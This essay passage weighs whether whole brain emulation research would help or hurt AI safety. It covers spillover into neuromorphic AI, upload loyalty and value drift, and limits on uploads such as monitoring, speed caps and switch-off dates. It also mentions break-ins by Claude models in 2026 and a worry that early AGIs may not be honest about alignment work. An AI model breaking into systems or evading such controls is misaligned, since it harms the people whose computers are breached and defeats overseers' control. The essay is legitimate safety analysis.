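Bensinger has also narrowed the disagreement by saying that a delay of a few years can be pivotal if people pair it with a way of turning those years into a lasting good outcome. A six-year delay would be enough, for example, if a second plan needed only six more years of human survival to succeed. By that standard, a twenty-year halt and a project that delivered capable uploads in 19.5 years could be pivotal together, although neither would be pivotal alone.

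### Where a funder's money would go

Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view and expects no halt has little reason to prioritize emulation tools, because they would likely come too late and the money could go to campaigning for a halt. When readers asked why MIRI did not invest heavily in uploading or other ways to enhance intelligence, someone apparently at the institute replied that it would probably make more sense to encourage others to do so.

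A funder who thinks a halt is fairly likely should start earlier, and should fund recordings of living tissue and long-running organoid experiments rather than another improvement in tracing. The tools for tracing and imaging will keep improving, while the slow work will take 15 years whenever it begins. If the imaginary project finished five of those years before a halt started, the halt would have to last 14.5 years instead of 19.5. At a 3% risk of collapse each year, the chance of the halt lasting long enough would rise from 55% to 64%.

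Emulation would also compete for money with other projects, such as gene editing to raise intelligence. One reader of MIRI's update claimed that geneticists already know enough gene variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Others doubted that gene editing could work so soon. If the claim is right, the first children edited this way would be old enough to do research after about 25 years, only slightly later than the imaginary project's uploads.

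Critch's view would favour public laboratories in several countries, with shared data and no single company holding the only uploads. That would cost more and might take longer, but it would give other governments less reason to fear the project.

The case for funding emulation as a safety measure is weakest on Christiano's view. He expects AI to become very useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and he thinks research is much easier to check than to produce. Scher and colleagues call any plan to rely on automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble, because the first AGIs might be neither capable enough to solve the problem nor honest enough to try. If Christiano is right, though, AI systems and the people checking them will have done most of the alignment research that uploads were meant to do before any uploads exist.

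## Could the products of weak tools be dangerous themselves?

An AI system's passive safety doesn't extend to what people make with its help. A program that works out how synapses change during learning may be unable to hurt anybody, but a company could use the rule it finds to build a far more capable AI. Two products of an emulation project might be dangerous. Long before it finished, the project would produce partial knowledge of how the brain works, which other people could use. If it succeeded, it would also produce uploads, who might become more powerful than any person has ever been.

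### The same scan on two lists

Arbital's entry on pivotal acts also lists some existential catastrophes. One begins with a scan of a human brain detailed enough to show synaptic vesicles, the tiny sacs in which neurons store their signalling chemicals. Researchers use the scan to work out the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum, and this rapidly leads to neuromorphic AI (AI that borrows its principles from the brain) with the wrong values. The same entry lists uploading people as a potential pivotal act, although uploading might begin with the same scan.

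In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom wrote that attempts at brain emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before they produced even a crude, distorted version of a human mind.

He also considered neuromorphic AI the most dangerous kind, for reasons given in Eth's *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). AI that engineers design from scratch is fairly orderly, and a faithful emulation inherits a person's compassion, but neuromorphic AI would be messy and lack that compassion. Eth plots safety against similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve, in which safety falls as AI becomes more brainlike and rises steeply only when the AI is nearly a copy of a person. A project that stalled most of the way to emulation could leave the world with AI near the bottom of this curve.

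*Superintelligence 27*, a later part of the study guide to Bostrom's book, summarises a different problem that would arise if emulation succeeded. Somebody would probably go on to build AI without the brain's limitations, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 40% risk of catastrophe and the transition to emulation carries 10%. Emulation first is then safer only if uploads cut the later risk from 40% to below 33%. If attempting emulation instead carries a 30% risk, because it might produce neuromorphic AI, uploads would have to cut the later risk to about 14%.

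Eth thinks emulation first would still be preferable, because fast, able and ethical uploads would be the people one would want working on the later transition. Salamon took a similar view in a talk for MIRI, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. She thought emulation might help people build safe AI, though it was not a stable resting point.

### Between 5% and 95%

The fullest argument against the research is *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, apparently by the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. He thinks a true human emulation would be very good for humanity, as would solving nearly all of the problem, but that solving between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad. He also thinks a project that makes much progress is far more likely to end up in that range than beyond it.

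The harm comes from what he calls partial brain emulations. A partial emulation is anything that reproduces part of what makes human brains so capable, even if it can't speak or think. A very accurate long-term simulation of one neuron would count. The brain's components differ enormously in how hard they are to measure and model, so researchers will learn to emulate some of them years before others. AI companies could enlarge the early ones and train them to be useful, without waiting for the components that make a person humane. For example, while one team treated an emulated mouse as a step towards a human, another could multiply the mouse's cortex and train the result.

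Benson-Tilsen is especially wary of using machine learning to fill gaps in the biology, which many of the narrow tools would do. Training a component to be useful is much easier than training it to work the way the human one does. Suppose a project copies 60% of the brain's learning machinery from real neurons and trains substitutes for the other 40% until the whole system performs well. The result might behave just like a person for thirty seconds, but the longer it kept learning, the more it would depend on the trained substitutes.

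A project could try to prevent the leak by working in secret until it had uploads, but he thinks sealing off something so large for so many years would be too difficult in practice. It could also try to copy the brain without understanding it. He doubts this would work, though he admits he gives little argument for that. Even if it did, anyone who could copy a whole brain could also copy a piece of cortex. Some people would already want the results. He mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to gather data for "the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain.

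Nobody has measured the 5% and 95% thresholds, but the argument doesn't depend on their exact values. Suppose a project that passes 5% has a one in ten chance of passing 95%. Even a successful project goes through the harmful range first, so for such projects to do more good than harm on average, a full emulation would have to do more than ten times as much good as a project's partial emulations do harm.

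The prediction is hard to test. Benson-Tilsen thinks AI has taken little from neuroscience so far because neuroscience hasn't got very far. He would therefore expect little spillover today whether or not there will be much later. He also says that he is not remotely an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently.

### What a connectome would give away

Byrnes, who doubts that anyone can upload a brain without understanding it, agrees that a project aiming at true human emulation would produce dangerous capabilities first. But in the discussion under the essay he defends one part of the work, connectomics.

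He thinks the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that this algorithm is the dangerous secret. Human drives come instead from a few thousand small groups of neurons deep in the brain, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. These groups are a large part of why people can be kind.

A whole-brain connectome would add little to what people know about the cortex, because small laboratories have already published thousands of studies of its circuits. A connectome is also a snapshot, so it might reveal what an animal has learned but not how it learns. It would be much more useful for understanding the drives. Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of the small cell groups involved each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take three centuries.

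AI companies can build powerful systems without knowing where compassion comes from, so they gain little from this knowledge, but somebody trying to build a compassionate AI might need it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, makes a similar case in IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, pointing out that existing brain maps omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. (Byrnes says he played some part in that essay, so it isn't independent support.)

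Benson-Tilsen is unsure about connectomics, and says his argument is mainly about projects aiming for complete emulations. He compares a funder of brain research to a buyer in a used-car lot. The lot probably contains a good deal, but a buyer who can't tell which car it is should shop elsewhere. He thinks many AI safety researchers were wrong to believe they were accepting a little acceleration in return for a lot of safety. Byrnes calls this an overreaction. He would require a large safety benefit in return for acceleration, but would not rule out the trade.

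Benson-Tilsen also suspects that if research is safe because it avoids the core of intelligence, it won't explain what a very intelligent mind ends up valuing. If that's right, connectomics would do less good than Byrnes hopes. But it wouldn't do more harm, and Byrnes's reasons for expecting little harm are specific and fairly convincing.

### If AI is racing ahead anyway

Some readers of the net-harm essay thought the spillover hardly mattered, because AI companies were advancing rapidly without help from brain research. One of them argued that companies can't use the spillover if governments ban AI research, and will build superintelligence without it if there is no ban. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives this view some support, estimating that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day.

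That estimate is an average, though. A 1% chance of a discovery that brings AGI forward by 100 days also averages out to one day, and Benson-Tilsen is worried about the projects that discover something.

He also has a good answer to the reader. The plan assumes that an upload could do something important that AI can't. If so, before finishing, the project must have put that ability into a computer, where AI companies could take it. If AI can already do everything an upload can, the upload comes too late to help much. This argument overlooks that people might want uploads because of the uploads' values. An upload no cleverer than existing AI might be worth having if people could trust it more, and it would give companies no new ability to take.

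A ban wouldn't remove the problem either. Benson-Tilsen thinks a long pause would have to discourage people from discovering new AI algorithms, and emulation research would be a respectable way to discover them. During such a pause, an algorithm learned from the brain might be the only advance in AI instead of one among many. A long pause would give emulation its best chance of arriving in time, but it is also when leaked algorithms would matter most.

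### Which stages carry the risk

Eth notes that neuromorphic AI requires more conceptual understanding of the brain than emulation does, and less knowledge of its details. Tracing neurons, imaging tissue and building microscopes supply details, so they should carry little of the risk. The structure-to-function map carries much more, especially its rules for how a brain learns. A full theory of what the brain's circuits are for would be riskier still.

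The order of the work also matters. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) tentatively suggests that scanning brains before fully understanding them may be safer, because there would be more emulations at the start. Also, if finished scans were already in storage when somebody discovered the learning rule, companies would have less time to exploit the rule before the first uploads were running. Narrow AI has helped most with scanning, so it would tend to push the research into this order.

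According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that emulation need not reveal the brain's algorithms and may not help AI very much. That is plausible if people can emulate a brain by copying it. Byrnes compares this copying to simulating a chip one transistor at a time, and says that even the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 video game Pong that way in real time.

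A project might leave out the learning rule and make uploads that last only a short time. Benson-Tilsen thinks an upload that lasts one minute would be about as useful as a language model. He also guessed how long each copy would have to last for large numbers of them, passing work to one another, to save the world. He was very doubtful about 30 minutes, thought five or ten hours plausible, and thought a month would probably be enough. But an upload that can work for a month needs much of the learning machinery that he fears companies would take.

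### A copy that cares about its original

Suppose nothing leaks and the uploads work. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), a forum essay, argues for trusting them on the grounds that a faster copy of you would care about you. Its writer is confident that a typical emulation would care about its original at least a little. If it became all-powerful, the writer argues, it would protect its original and not let anyone take her apart for atoms. The writer thinks some people's emulations could be almost perfectly loyal.

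The writer admits that an emulation would drift away from its original over time unless somebody took precautions. The link between them could also break if somebody ran the upload at the speed in Yudkowsky's example, 10,000 times faster than everything else, until it went insane. To an upload at that speed, a person talking at 150 words a minute would seem to take more than an hour over each word, so Yudkowsky's fifty researchers could talk only to one another.

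The rest of humanity would also need much more from an emulation than that it care about its original. One reader of the essay had met a chief executive who was charming, good with people and almost completely amoral. A perfect copy of him would be loyal to him and just as amoral. Another reader feared that people would run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they liked to them.

A third reader said that his values had changed over ten years and that the values of a faster copy would change sooner. The writer replied that people usually endorse such changes. The reader thought this was mostly a tautology, since people always judge the change by their newest values, and he seems right. Even if every upload approved of its own new values, that would not reassure anyone else.

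The 2026 memo questions whether an emulated human would be more trustworthy than an AI, since engineers can see much more of what happens inside a language model. It adds that drugs and small genetic differences already alter personality, and making somebody far more intelligent would be a much larger intervention. Eth replies to part of this by noting that psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. Their experience would help with an upload living at roughly human speed, but none of it comes from people who have lived for a century in four days.

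(One reader of the study guide suggested emulating elephants, which don't hunt or make war. Another pointed out that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.)

### Could a kind person do it by accident?

In a debate among readers of MIRI's 2024 strategy update, one thought that even the nicest human, once uploaded, enhanced and run for millions of subjective years, could wipe out everybody else by mistake. A physics experiment might go wrong, or the upload might decide that everyone would be happier in a hive mind. On this view, people are fairly safe from one another now mainly because nobody is vastly more powerful than everyone else.

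Another reader replied that much greater intelligence should make such mistakes easier to foresee. If enhanced people still couldn't foresee them, this reader argued, alignment looked hopeless and a pause would only postpone disaster. The first reader was not persuaded, because even the smartest people make mistakes, and wanted the pause to last until the world agreed to accept the remaining risk.

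The risk depends heavily on how long the uploads run. If an upload has a one-in-a-million chance of making a fatal mistake in each year of work, fifty uploads working for a subjective century, or 5,000 researcher-years, have a total risk of about 0.5%. Over the 500,000 researcher-years of Yudkowsky's full calendar year, the risk rises to about 39%. A limited job is therefore much safer than an open-ended one. Early uploads are also unlikely to run for millions of years, since a single million would take 200,000 calendar years at five times normal speed.

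### Many uploads, enhanced slowly

One proposal in the MIRI exchange was to upload many people with a range of values and temperaments, and enhance them all slowly so that none got far ahead. The 2025 essay likewise favors uploading more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, with the first groups carefully selected. If some turned out to be evil, the others would band together against them, as people do now.

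Suppose each candidate who passes the selection has a 2% chance of being dangerous. Among ten uploads, the chance of at least one dangerous person is 18%, and among fifty it is 64%. More uploads make a dangerous one more likely, but also make it harder for that one to win. This is a good trade only if no upload can copy itself or speed itself up without permission, because one sociopath with a thousand copies would outnumber the other 49.

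Such limits depend on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computing power, and more likely to be destabilising if thieves can easily take it. They tentatively favour open research if people can secure the computers that run emulations. Openness would make it harder for one group to monopolise uploads, but it would give AI companies everything Benson-Tilsen wants to keep from them. The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 also make it less safe to assume that computers can be secured.

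Careful selection might not last. Eth expects that an early public debate would favour ethical candidates, but if companies later chose whom to copy, they would look for profitable workers. Slow enhancement has a similar problem. A reader of the essay imagined one company that used only human uploads and a rival that built minds able to hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for people. The writer suggested using regulation to shut the rival down, which would require somebody with the power to do so.

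The limits could also wrong the uploads. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that developers should avoid both creating AI that threatens humanity and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration. An upload would have a strong claim to such consideration. Constant monitoring, a cap on its speed and a date for switching it off might all make it safer, but people would call the same treatment of someone with a body imprisonment, or worse. Such treatment could even make the upload more dangerous. According to the other 2025 essay, an emulation that had to work constantly for no reward might turn against its original.

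### Does the original conclusion return?

The net-harm case concerns the condition that a pivotal act must improve humanity's prospects. If emulation research makes catastrophe more likely on balance, it isn't a pivotal act, however weak or strong the AI behind it. This doesn't show that the tools are too capable to be passively safe, because a tracing program doesn't cross the danger threshold when somebody misuses a connectome.

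The doubts about uploads apply equally to Yudkowsky's own fifty researchers, so they are no reason to prefer a strong AI to a weak one. Spillover is a stronger objection to weak tools than to a strong AI, because a powerful AGI might develop working uploads from scratch inside one laboratory, whereas narrow tools would probably take decades and involve many laboratories, most of them publishing as they went.

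Yudkowsky's conclusion still applies in one respect. An upload that could out-think the AI companies, or police them, would be a powerful general intelligence running on a computer. It could be safe only because of its values and the limits placed on it, not because it was weak. People who used weak tools to create it would still have to trust a powerful mind, though they could choose one that began as someone they knew.
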